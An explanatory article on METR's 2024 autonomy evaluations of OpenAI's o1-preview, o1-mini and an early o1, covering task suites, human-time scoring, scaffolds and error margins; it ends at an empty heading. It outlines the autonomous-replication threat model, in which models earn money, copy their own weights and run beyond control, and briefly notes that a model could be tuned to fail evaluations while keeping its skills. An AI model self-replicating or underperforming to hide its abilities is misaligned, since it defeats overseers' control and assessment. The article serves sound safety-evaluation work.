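# METR's pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1

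## What METR tested and how it measured performance

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's first reasoning models before their release: o1-preview and o1-mini in late August and early September, then an early version of o1 later in the year. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. METR wanted to find out how long and complicated a task such a model could complete on a computer by itself. The models' scores depended a good deal on the software METR put around them, and METR warned that the models could probably do more than it had measured.

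### The evaluator and the models

METR was ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, until December 2023, when it became a separate nonprofit and took its present name. Beth Barnes, who co-founded it after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, says in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that its basic mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". The o1 tests followed similar work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and on GPT-4o in August 2024, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. METR also states there that it accepts no compensation for this work.

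OpenAI (2024) described the models in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a release. o1-preview was the early version of o1, and o1-mini was a faster version that was especially good at coding. OpenAI wrote that through training, the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. Long tasks require these habits, which is one reason an evaluator of autonomy would be interested in the models.

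METR began the first round with a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, which may differ from the finished product. OpenAI labeled this checkpoint o1-preview-early, and METR received o1-preview itself about a week later. In the second round, METR had only an early checkpoint of o1.

| Round | Models | METR's access | Results published | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | o1-preview-early, o1-mini, o1-preview | August 26 to September 9, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) |
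| Second | Early checkpoint of o1 | Before o1's release in December 2024 | December 2024; METR's own report on January 31, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) |

The labels in the last column are needed because Anthropic gave two different models the same name, one in June 2024 and one in October. (Barnes, showing both on one graph that autumn, asked Anthropic to please fix its naming schemes.)

### Why test general ability to act alone

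A danger that METR calls autonomous replication and adaptation shaped its tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined it by what a system can do unaided. Such a system can make money through freelance work or crime, spend it on computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines and improve its own setup. It can also notice when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

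A system can meet the definition without being able to steal its own weights from its developer, because a person could leak or steal them instead. Kinniment and colleagues worried about these abilities in particular because they make every other risk harder to limit. Once copies run outside anyone's control, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of them might do over years, including training better successors.

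Because nobody can test this directly, Barnes told Filan, METR works backwards from a story of how something goes badly wrong to the activities it involves, and then to tasks that a computer can run and repeat. A system trying to get computing power might, for example, have to find a criminal group willing to rent it servers while a government tries to prevent the deal. An evaluator cannot let a model do that, and the closest legal imitation might take weeks and use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. So METR builds a larger number of shorter, cheaper tasks that require the same skills, and accepts that some realism is lost at each step.

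METR tested whole jobs from beginning to end so that it didn't have to guess which skill matters. Testing only for the one skill that models lack would be much quicker, but Barnes said people are bad at identifying it. They have often said that a test would require human-level intelligence, and then a model has passed it in an unexpected way. A medical exam is a fair guide to how good a doctor a person will be, but a much worse guide for a model. METR also included ordinary software work in its suite, on the theory that a model's general ability to work alone will limit how well it can do the dangerous things.

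METR made all the tasks easier than real cybercrime, replication or automated AI research, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the fullest open account of the suite (DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model with downloadable weights). An agent that matches people on the suite may therefore still be harmless, while an agent that fails is probably incapable of those real activities. The suite is mostly valuable for this negative result. METR hoped to give an upper bound, a level of capability that it was confident the model did not exceed, so a score that is too low is the worst kind of error.

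Even a perfect upper bound would cover only this family of risks. METR (2024) acknowledged in an example protocol for testing autonomy that an extraordinarily persuasive model with poor computer skills could be very dangerous and still fall below every threshold. The same is true of a model that gives good advice on weapons but cannot act on it.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, an evaluator runs it in a loop with tools. The combination is called an agent, and the software that runs the loop is called the scaffold. In the cycle Kinniment and colleagues describe, the scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the available actions. The model writes any reasoning, then an action, typically a computer command. The scaffold runs that command on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that METR can reset), adds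 the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. To summarize a file, for example, the model would write a command that displays the file, receive the contents, then write and submit the summary. A hard task can take more than a hundred such steps.

Scaffolds differ a lot, and a score depends on both the model and its scaffold. In the following sections, a baseline agent is a model running in METR's simple standard scaffold, with no changes made for that model. An adapted agent is a model running in a scaffold that METR changed to suit it (METR calls the o1 version "elicited"). The scaffold METR used for DeepSeek-V3 shows how far such changes can go. At every step, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest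 average, which gives the model several chances to avoid a bad move.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through a better scaffold, a better prompt or additional training. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give several reasons for measuring a model with such improvements. Someone who steals the model can retrain it. Once a developer releases it widely, users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. A developer could also, in principle, have adjusted the model to fail the evaluator's particular tasks while keeping the underlying skills, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

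METR adjusts the scaffold on a development set of tasks and measures performance on a separate test set, so that elicitation doesn't tailor the scaffold to the test tasks. In the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, the development set had seven task families, none of which counted toward the score.

### The tasks and the people who did them

OpenAI's system card cites an August 2024 METR research update for the method used to test o1-preview and o1-mini. METR had agents attempt multi-step tasks from start to finish in virtual environments. Its suite for o1-preview had 77 tasks, but it later discarded one because of a scoring fault. The remaining 76 belong to 30 families, and the tasks in each family share a setup and a scoring system. For example, a web hacking family might contain one task about SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) and another about cross-site scripting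 (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers).

Most tasks concern cyberattack, AI research, autonomous replication or general software engineering. They take a human from about five minutes to about eight hours. To solve them, a model has to use a command line, look at the results and revise its work. A later section covers a separate set of seven research tasks.

METR keeps most of the families private so that solutions do not end up in training data, but the protocol it published in March 2024 describes the kinds of task it was using at the time:

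| Human working time | Examples |
|---|---|
| 4 to 15 minutes | Small debugging problems, simple programs |
| 15 to 60 minutes | Repairing a Linux server, working out what a short program does |
| 1 to 4 hours | Inferring a hidden function from its outputs, making a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email |
| 4 to 16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper, building a fast board-game AI |

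A program scores each attempt. In the 2025 account, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success for both people and agents, and acknowledged that this threshold was too high for some tasks and too low for others. METR ran almost every model at least five times on each task because it had found that success can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt.

For a human comparison, METR hired skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt the same tasks. Most first had to pass a moderately hard test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and then worked only in the field they had passed. They connected remotely to the same kind of virtual machine that the agents used, with the same resources. The one deliberate difference was that baseliners could browse the internet to look things up. They could not use language models or download files into the machine.

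METR's protocol gives practical reasons for using human time to measure task difficulty. Time is fairly objective, and it converts into money, so one can compare the cost of a person with the cost of a model. Another argument is that if a model has some chance of going wrong at each step, and longer tasks have more steps, its success rate should fall as human time rises. METR acknowledged in the same document that hours of human work are "not a great metric of task difficulty for models", but later evidence was more favorable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR study with a larger set of tasks, found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. Individual tasks of the same length still differed widely in how hard they were for models.

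### From a share of tasks to minutes of human work

The percentage of tasks that an agent completes means little on its own, because it depends on how many easy tasks the suite contains. Adding twenty tasks that take five minutes each would make every agent look better. Scoring people on the same scale removes much of this problem, since the extra easy tasks raise the human percentage too.

METR converts an agent's score into a human-time equivalent, which is the time limit at which human baseliners would complete the same share of the tasks as the agent. To calculate it, METR averages the agent's success rates over all the tasks, then adjusts the time limit until the share of all the tasks that the baseliners finished within it equals that average. Barnes (2024), in an October talk titled *METR Updates & Research Directions*, drew such limits as lines across a graph of model scores to show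 which line each model reached.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A suite has ten tasks, and an agent attempts each of them five times.

| Human time in minutes (invented) | 5 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 240 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's successes in five runs (invented) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent succeeds in 25 of its 50 runs, or 50%. People with a limit of 40 minutes finish the five shortest tasks, which is also 50%. The agent's human-time equivalent is therefore 40 minutes.

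That figure summarizes successes spread over nearly the whole range of task lengths, whereas a person with a 40-minute limit does all of the short tasks and none of the long ones. This agent completes the 40-minute task in only two runs out of five, does equally well on a task that takes a person two and a half hours, and sometimes fails a task that takes eight minutes. The scale is also uneven, because for this agent a rise from 50% to 60% would add 20 minutes to its time equivalent, but a rise from 80% to 90% would add 90 minutes.

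Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original), the comparison model for o1-preview, completed about 40% of the tasks, comparable to what the baseliners completed in about 35 minutes, according to second-hand accounts of METR's October 2024 report on that model. If all 77 tasks count equally, 40% is about 31 tasks.

In February 2025 METR got a similar answer from a different calculation. It fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures and used it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which METR now calls the time horizon. METR put DeepSeek-V3's at slightly over 30 minutes and judged the model comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original). Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% gives shorter time horizons, and none of the models METR compared, including o1, exceeded 20 minutes at that level.

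Thirty-five minutes is well below the level that worried Barnes, who said in her October talk that she felt "pretty fine" about models that fall short of what a person can do in a day. She argued that a system that cannot pursue a goal coherently for a day would be badly handicapped in almost any dangerous scenario, and she thought the same was probably true for periods of weeks. This was a judgment that METR had not tested experimentally. By that standard, moderate measurement errors would not have changed the conclusion, since even a true figure of two hours for Claude would have been well under a day.

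### How much the minutes can bear

The human times are the least certain part of the measurement. METR had only a few attempts per task, and people's times on the same task varied substantially. For 12 of the tasks, METR had no successful expert baseline because the baseliners lacked the necessary expertise. It took the times for three of these from less rigorous trial runs and estimated the other nine by studying the task. METR also did not give people a 35-minute limit. It asked them to complete each task and timed them, without telling them how to balance speed and care. People who knew they had half an hour would presumably work differently, and if they would work faster, the published equivalents overstate the models' performance.

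Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. A later study by Kwa and colleagues drew on 558 human attempts at its longer tasks but based task lengths on only the 286 that succeeded. The people who succeed at a hard task are likely to be the more skilled ones, so their times probably make the task look shorter than it would be for a typical expert. This may understate the length of tasks a model can complete.

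Estimates of human time depend heavily on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own programming chores, the same study found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio applied to the 77 tasks, Claude's 35 minutes would shrink to between two and seven. It very likely does not apply in full, because those tasks are self-contained and nobody comes to them with years of familiarity. Still, "35 minutes of human work" means 35 minutes of work by a capable newcomer.

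The tasks have weaknesses too. Few of them took people more than four hours, so the suite is of limited use for measuring strong models. METR made some tasks much tidier than their real equivalents so that a program could score them. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which dates from the early version of the suite, says the tasks are only loosely connected to particular threats and are closer to a measure of general professional skill in engineering and research. METR also discarded runs that ended in a server error, which may have raised scores slightly because careless agents cause some of those errors.

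Chance also limits how precise the scores are. If the 77 tasks were an independent random sample of all the tasks one might care about, the 95% margin around a score of 40% would be about 11 percentage points either way, or 29% to 51%. This is a rough calculation using the textbook formula for a proportion, not METR's own figure. In the invented suite above, those two scores would correspond to roughly 15 and 40 minutes. Averaging over repeated runs narrows the margin somewhat. But tasks in the same family resemble each other, and if each of the 30 families counted as one independent observation, the margin would widen to about 18 points. METR has since enlarged its collection, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) counts 228 tasks in the current version.

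METR's suite shows whether o1-preview did better or worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet more reliably than it measures either model's time horizon in minutes, provided that the scaffold worked equally well for both. Kwa and colleagues reported wide error bars for each model's time horizon, but found that the errors are correlated across models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's result. Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

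## The test of o1-preview and o1-mini, August and September 2024

METR's standard scaffold did not suit both models equally well. With it, o1-preview scored below models that were already public. After METR changed the scaffold, o1-preview matched the best of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original). The significance of that tie depends on what METR changed and how the same changes affected other models.

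### Two weeks of access

OpenAI gave METR the models one at a time, and METR's testing ended on September 9, three days before the system card came out.

| Model | Access began | Days until September 9 | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | Monday, August 26 | 14 | 10 |
| o1-mini | Wednesday, August 28 | 12 | 8 |
| o1-preview | Tuesday, September 3 | 6 | 5 |

(The working days include the first and last day and leave out Labor Day, September 2.)

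METR had little time for a suite of this size. If it followed its usual practice of at least five runs per task, one agent needed at least 385 runs for the 77 tasks, and two models in two scaffolds needed at least 1,540. Some runs take more than a hundred steps. METR also had to look at what went wrong, change the scaffold and try again. It may have settled for fewer runs. It probably did much of the scaffold work on the early checkpoint and on o1-mini, since it received o1-preview with only a working week left.

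Results from one checkpoint don't always carry over to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, a near-final o1-preview solved about 27% of the high-school-level hacking puzzles, and the final version solved 43%. Outside commentators later complained that METR's access was too short.

### The baseline result

METR's basic scaffold at the time, Modular, used only one model. Kwa and colleagues describe it as a basic agent loop that runs one command at a time, with access to Python and command-line tools, and does some simple trimming when the history exceeds the model's context window.

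With this simple baseline agent, o1-preview did worse than public models on the suite. OpenAI, summarizing METR's findings, wrote that both o1 models "seemed to struggle to use tools and respond appropriately to feedback from the environment". But they seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans, and giving advice or suggesting corrections. These are impressions, without a separate score for each skill.

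A model could plan better and write better code than other models and still score below them, because an agent's score depends on what it gets done. On a task like repairing a Linux server, a model might diagnose the fault correctly and write a perfect configuration file on the first attempt. The server stays broken if the model then puts a command in a format that the scaffold cannot read, or carries on as though the command had worked when the output contains an error message. If a program marks the task only as done or not done, the model gets no credit for the correct diagnosis.

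Small weaknesses of this kind add up quickly over a long task. In an invented example, a task takes 30 steps and a model handles each one correctly 95% of the time. If any uncorrected error ruins the run and the model corrects none, it succeeds in about 21% of attempts (0.95³⁰). If it notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5% and it succeeds in about 47% of attempts, with no change in the quality of its plans. Many errors in real tasks do no harm, but the example shows how a model that responds poorly to feedback can lose half its score.

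This pattern fits OpenAI's description of the training. OpenAI had not trained the models to use tools for running code or editing files. For its own autonomy tests, it wrote simple software that extracted the Python commands from the o1 models' answers and ran them. In its hacking tests, OpenAI found that the models often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly, or failed to switch when a strategy was not working. It also saw them correct mistakes in their code, so they could use feedback at least some of the time.

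METR had already addressed this kind of result in its elicitation guidelines, published in March 2024. Under those guidelines, a new model should not do noticeably worse than earlier generations on basic agent skills, such as following instructions and using tools in the required format. If it does, the evaluator has probably not finished preparing it. METR also tells evaluators who have several versions of a scaffold to use the one that scores highest.

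METR wanted to know what somebody could get out of o1-preview with a moderate amount of work, and a low score that a few days of programming can raise underestimates that. The baseline score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to put the model into an ordinary agent loop. For that customer, poor tool use is a real weakness, and a score that corrects for it would be too high.

### How METR adapted the scaffold

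OpenAI's summary mentions two changes to the basic scaffold, in which one model does everything and the scaffold runs the first command it receives. The o1 models instead gave advice to other models, and the agent selected among several options at each step. OpenAI called the result "slightly adapted" and did not specify which models received the advice, how many options there were or how the agent chose between them.

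According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR originally developed a scaffold called Triframe for use with o1-preview. In Triframe, which METR later used for DeepSeek-V3, an advisor plans, actors propose commands and raters choose among them.

Triframe is a guide to the September 2024 design but may not be identical to it. In their 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues list Triframe as the scaffold for o1 and duet as the scaffold for o1-preview, but they do not describe duet's steps. The two designs may also have divided the roles differently. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, describes Triframe as "a single-model plan-and-vote loop", meaning that one model advises, acts and rates, whereas in September 2024 the o1 models advised other models.

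METR had found the o1 models good at planning and making corrections but bad at operating tools, so advising would suit them. When o1-preview recommends what to do and a model with better tool skills does it, the agent benefits from o1-preview's advice and avoids much of its weakness with tools.

Choosing among several proposed commands also helps, provided the agent can judge them well. Suppose a model proposes a sound command 80% of the time. If it makes three independent proposals, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), but an agent that picks among them at random will still choose a sound one only 80% of the time. METR thought the o1 models were good at something close to this kind of judgment. The proposals are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because a model that misunderstands a task will tend to misunderstand it all three times. Triframe deals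 with this by asking for some commands generated without regard to the plan.

Kwa and colleagues give examples of how o1-preview behaved with its own scaffold. It edited Python scripts without trouble, whereas GPT-4o, running in Modular, sometimes wrote a script by issuing a separate command for every line. Another task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o searched for the tallest building completed in 1972, while o1-preview correctly included everything built up to that year. The building example concerns understanding the question, where one would expect a reasoning model to do well. The file editing is more surprising given the baseline result, and it suggests that the right scaffold could remove much of the trouble with tools.

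### The tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

With the adapted scaffold, agents using o1-preview and o1-mini performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) did in METR's baseline scaffold. METR concluded that the models did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. If "about as well" means roughly the same score, the adapted agents shared Claude's human-time equivalent of about 35 minutes. The adapted o1-preview agent also made some progress on two of seven harder research tasks. METR thought all these results understated what the models could do.

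The comparison appears uneven because METR had modified the scaffold to help the o1 agents, while Claude used the plain one. Getting advice and choosing among several options might help any model. METR tested this by trying the changes on other models, and OpenAI reported that the effects were smaller and mixed.

| | Baseline scaffold | Scaffold adapted to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Below public models | Similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) in the baseline scaffold |
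| Other models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) is the best | Smaller, mixed changes from their baseline scores |

The most informative result is that the other models, on the whole, gained much less from the new scaffold than o1-preview did. This means most of o1-preview's gain came from how well the scaffold suited it, rather than from changes that would help any model, and that the baseline scaffold had understated its ability. The result also makes the tie with Claude more credible. However, OpenAI's text describes the other models only as a group, so it doesn't show how much Claude itself gained, and even a modest gain would have put Claude ahead again.

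#### Extra computation

Selecting among options takes more computation than running the first one. For each action, Triframe requires a plan, six proposed commands and two sets of ratings, so the model has to produce at least nine pieces of text, compared with one in Modular. The September scaffold may have used fewer. Other models that METR ran with the same changes presumably got the extra calls too, which rules out the simplest concern, that more calls would help every model equally.

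An o1 agent would use more computation than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) agent even in an identical scaffold, because o1 writes a long chain of thought each time the scaffold calls it and Claude did not. The headline comparison is also between an o1 agent that makes many calls and a Claude agent that makes few. The two agents tied on score, but the o1-preview agent very probably cost more to run.

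The higher cost would matter a lot to somebody choosing a model for paid work. It matters less to an evaluator trying to find out what a model could do if misused, because a tenfold increase in the cost of a task that takes a person half an hour is unlikely to stop anyone. METR's guidelines list using more computation on each action among the features that it expected developers' own agents to have.

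#### The advised model

In the adapted agent, o1-preview advised another model, so the agent's score reflects the work of both. Measuring o1-preview's contribution would require knowing how well the other model does without it. Suppose the pair completes 40% of the tasks. If the other model completes 38% alone, o1-preview's advice adds two percentage points, and the tie with Claude mostly reflects the other model's ability. If the other model completes 20% alone, the advice doubles its score.

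The tests on other models could distinguish these cases if METR made each one the adviser and kept the same partner, because a weak adviser would then produce a weak team. If METR instead had each model advise itself, the smaller gains might only mean that a model learns little from its own advice, and o1-preview's gain might come partly from having a partner. OpenAI's summary is consistent with both arrangements.

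Pairing o1-preview with another model is less of a problem for a risk assessment than for a ranking of models. Anyone who can use o1-preview can also use another model alongside it, so the pair is a realistic example of what a user could build. A ranking such as "o1-preview matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is harder to defend because it describes one model, and METR measured two working together.

#### Unequal effort

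METR changed the scaffold with o1-preview in mind and then tried the changes on the other models. It did not spend those two weeks looking for the changes that would help Claude most. Starace argues that if one model runs in its best scaffold and another does not, the comparison measures the scaffolds as well as the models. By Starace's account, the same imbalance continued in METR's later time-horizon study, for which METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter elicitation for the rest.

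Some evidence suggests that Claude had room to improve. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. The name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" covers two models, the study's tasks differ from METR's, and software repair may respond unusually well to scaffolding. Still, a gap of 29 percentage points makes it hard to treat Claude's baseline score as the best it could do.

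METR also made the two changes together, so the reported results don't show whether the advice or the selection among options accounted for most of the improvement, or whether neither helps much without the other. The difference matters for evaluating the next unusual model, because having a model advise a partner specifically addresses poor tool use, while selecting among options might help with many kinds of mistake.

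### Were the o1 models a special case?

Later experiments support the idea that a scaffold can suit one model and not another. In preliminary measurements from 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 does better with Triframe, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct, a simple loop very similar to Modular. This is roughly the same pattern as in September 2024.

Starace found equally uneven effects, but in a different pattern. He ran five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by at most 6 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 14, or by 28 after Starace removed runs affected by a software fault. One scaffold, which had a planner, an actor and a rater, was inspired by Triframe. On the harder tasks, it scored higher than the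 simple loop with Anthropic's models but not with the others, nearly the reverse of METR's preliminary finding.

The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, gave the simple loop different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and changed Triframe's design considerably. But together they make a rule such as "OpenAI's models need advisers and Anthropic's don't" hard to believe, so an evaluator has to try different combinations of model and scaffold. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data contradicted this.

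o1-preview looks unusual because a little work moved it from below the public models to level with the best one. Starace cites a comparison by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks, in which absolute scores changed with the scaffold but the ranking of the agents stayed fairly stable.

In 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. METR randomly resampled its results many times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that the companies built these products mainly for use with a person checking in, so they may have no special advantage on tasks that an agent does alone.

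The difference most likely comes from training. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to use the tools that METR's tasks depend on, so a scaffold that gave part of the job to another model could make up for the missing skill. A model that already uses tools well has less to gain from that change, although Starace's results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that such a model may still gain from other changes.

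## The test of an early o1 version, reported in December 2024

The early version of o1 needed the same kind of help as o1-preview. In METR's plain scaffold it did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and in an adapted scaffold it did much better. OpenAI summarized the test in the system card that it released with o1 in December 2024, and METR published its own results on January 31, 2025. According to second-hand accounts, they were:

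| Model | Scaffold | Human-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Baseline | About 1 hour |
| Early checkpoint of o1 | Baseline | Slightly lower than Claude's |
| Early checkpoint of o1 | Adapted | About 2 hours |

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary, which compares the adapted agent to "humans given a 2-hour time limit per task attempt".

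In September, the adapted o1-preview agent had roughly tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original), at about 35 minutes. About three months later, the adapted o1 agent reached more than three times that. The comparison is fairly even because METR had adapted both agents, although the scaffold had probably improved along with the model. A METR researcher wrote that adapting the scaffold helped o1 about as much as it had helped o1-preview, where the work had taken only a few days of human effort.

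The comparison with Claude is less fair because o1's twofold lead again depends on a scaffold that METR adapted to o1 but not to Claude.

Kwa and colleagues later ran o1 and Claude about five times each on six of METR's own programming tasks, and the code's maintainers graded the results. On a bug caused by a missing folder, o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 and Claude 0.45. On another small fix, Claude averaged 1.0 and o1 0.85. Both scored zero on the other four tasks. Six tasks are too few to rank the models, but the results show no sign of a large gap on ordinary work.

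### What a doubling in human time means

An agent with twice the human-time equivalent does not complete twice as many tasks. In the invented ten-task suite from earlier, people finish six tasks when given one hour and seven when given two, so doubling the time increases the number of completed tasks by only a sixth.

METR's tasks take people from about 5 minutes to about 8 hours, a range of about 6.6 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the time limit would add about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks people complete. They would complete about 54% of the tasks with a one-hour limit (log₂(60/5) ÷ log₂(480/5)) and about 70% with a two-hour limit, or about 42 and 54 tasks in a suite of 77.

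The even spread is a crude assumption, since METR had few tasks longer than four hours. But it implies a completion rate of 43% for a time limit of 35 minutes, close to the roughly 40% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) achieved. So the adapted o1 agent probably completed about 30% more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and failed about a third fewer. Human time may be the better measure, because counting tasks gives a five-minute chore the same weight as a five-hour project, but the change in hours sounds larger than the change in the underlying score.

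The estimates in hours are also imprecise. With 77 independent tasks, a score of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points from chance alone. Assuming again that the tasks are evenly spread, that range corresponds to between an hour and a quarter and a little over three hours.

Kwa and colleagues put o1's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about 39 minutes, so the December result should not be read as showing that o1 can do two-hour tasks. They used a different mix of tasks from the December test, including some that take people up to 30 hours. Their method also gives low figures for people. METR's baseliners, whom it paid for up to eight hours per task, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on hard tasks and moving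 to others.

### The advisor, the actor and the rater

The adapted o1 agent divided each step among an advisor, an actor and a rater. METR describes the same roles in Triframe, so Triframe's published steps are a good guide to how this agent worked, though some details may have differed.

Each role is a request to a language model with its own instructions. If o1 filled all three roles in December, as one model does in the published Triframe, the two-hour score reflects a single model's performance, unlike o1-preview's score in September.

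| Role | What the model receives | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The task and the record of earlier steps | One plan | The plan rests on a wrong diagnosis |
| Actor | The task and the record, with the plan for three proposals and without it for three | Six possible commands | All six share a misunderstanding |
| Rater | The task, the record and the six commands | Two scores for each command, from −2 to 2 | A bad command gets the best score |

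Suppose that an agent has to repair a website that will not load. The advisor's plan is to read the server's error log before changing anything. The actors might then propose these commands, and the raters might score them as follows (all invented):

| Proposed command | Written with the plan? | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the log for recent errors | Yes | 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| Display the end of the log | Yes | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
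| Display the whole log | Yes | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Check whether the disk is full | No | 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Restart the server | No | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| Submit the task as finished | No | −2, −2 | −2.0 |

The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the record, discards the other five commands and starts again with a new plan. If the search finds nothing because a full disk kept the server from writing its log, the agent will need a proposal that departs from the plan, such as the disk check. Scoring each command twice limits the effect of one inaccurate rating. But if the scores are whole numbers, the average can take only nine values, so ties for first place must be fairly common.

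The raters are seriously limited because they must judge a command before anyone knows what it will do. They also compare only options for the next command, so an agent can choose a sensible one every time and still spend hours on a hopeless approach. The published steps include no way to undo a command that turns out badly.

#### What the loop costs

Each Triframe step makes nine calls but takes about as long as three calls in a row, because the calls for the commands can run at the same time, and so can the two for the ratings. The evaluator still pays for all nine. A 100-step task uses 900 calls, compared with 100 in the plain scaffold.

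The extra calls can also use up an agent's budget. METR limited each DeepSeek-V3 run to 10 hours and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That averages about 2,200 tokens per call over 900 calls, compared with 20,000 in a plain loop of 100 steps. A reasoning model can use thousands of tokens on one chain of thought, so an evaluator who adds roles without raising the limit may cut off the long tasks that matter most. In its 2026 comparison of scaffolds, METR gave GPT-5 a limit of 16 million tokens per run.

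#### Which models it helps

METR's 2026 account treats Triframe as suited to reasoning models in general, but Triframe also significantly improved the performance of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 was good at programming and answering questions but bad at acting as an agent, even with METR's basic scaffold, which worked well for most leading models. METR thought that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model to act as an agent. The explanation for o1-preview's trouble with tools is similar, which suggests that Triframe's loop mainly makes up for a lack of practice at acting as an agent.

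#### How o1 failed in Triframe

Kwa and colleagues read 32 of o1's failed runs and 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

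They interpreted the drop in repeated failed actions as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. Part of the drop may be due to the scaffold, since o1 ran in Triframe and GPT-4 in the plain loop, and an agent that chooses among six commands has more chances to avoid one that has already failed.

Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. In these runs the agent submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer, often before it had looked at all the code it needed. If Triframe treats a submission like any other command, the raters must have rated submitting above carrying on. Single errors rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks, but submitting too soon does.

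Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1's failures may have come from harder tasks, since it had solved more of the easy ones, or that the habit may be specific to o1. In her October 2024 talk, before o1's release, Barnes guessed that o1 was not very good at being an agent and "mostly tries to do things in one step". Such an agent would tend to submit its first answer instead of testing it and making a new plan.

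### The newly solved reasoning task

The early o1 was more impressive at reasoning than at carrying out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model succeeded on a reasoning task that METR had not seen any public model complete. OpenAI did not describe the task further, and METR keeps most of its tasks private.

The importance of a single success depends on how often other models had tried the task. A model with a 10% chance of solving it on each run would fail five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so METR could easily have missed the ability in one older model. But if ten models each had that chance and made five attempts, all 50 would fail only about 0.5% of the time. METR had tested several public models by then, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, though ruling it out would require knowing the number of runs.

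The new success hardly affects the two-hour result, because one task out of 77 adds at most 1.3 percentage points to the score. It is more useful as evidence of what o1 might do with better tools. Although o1 could solve this problem, it did slightly worse overall than Claude in the plain scaffold, so the baseline score was a poor guide to its reasoning.

### Which version of o1 METR tested

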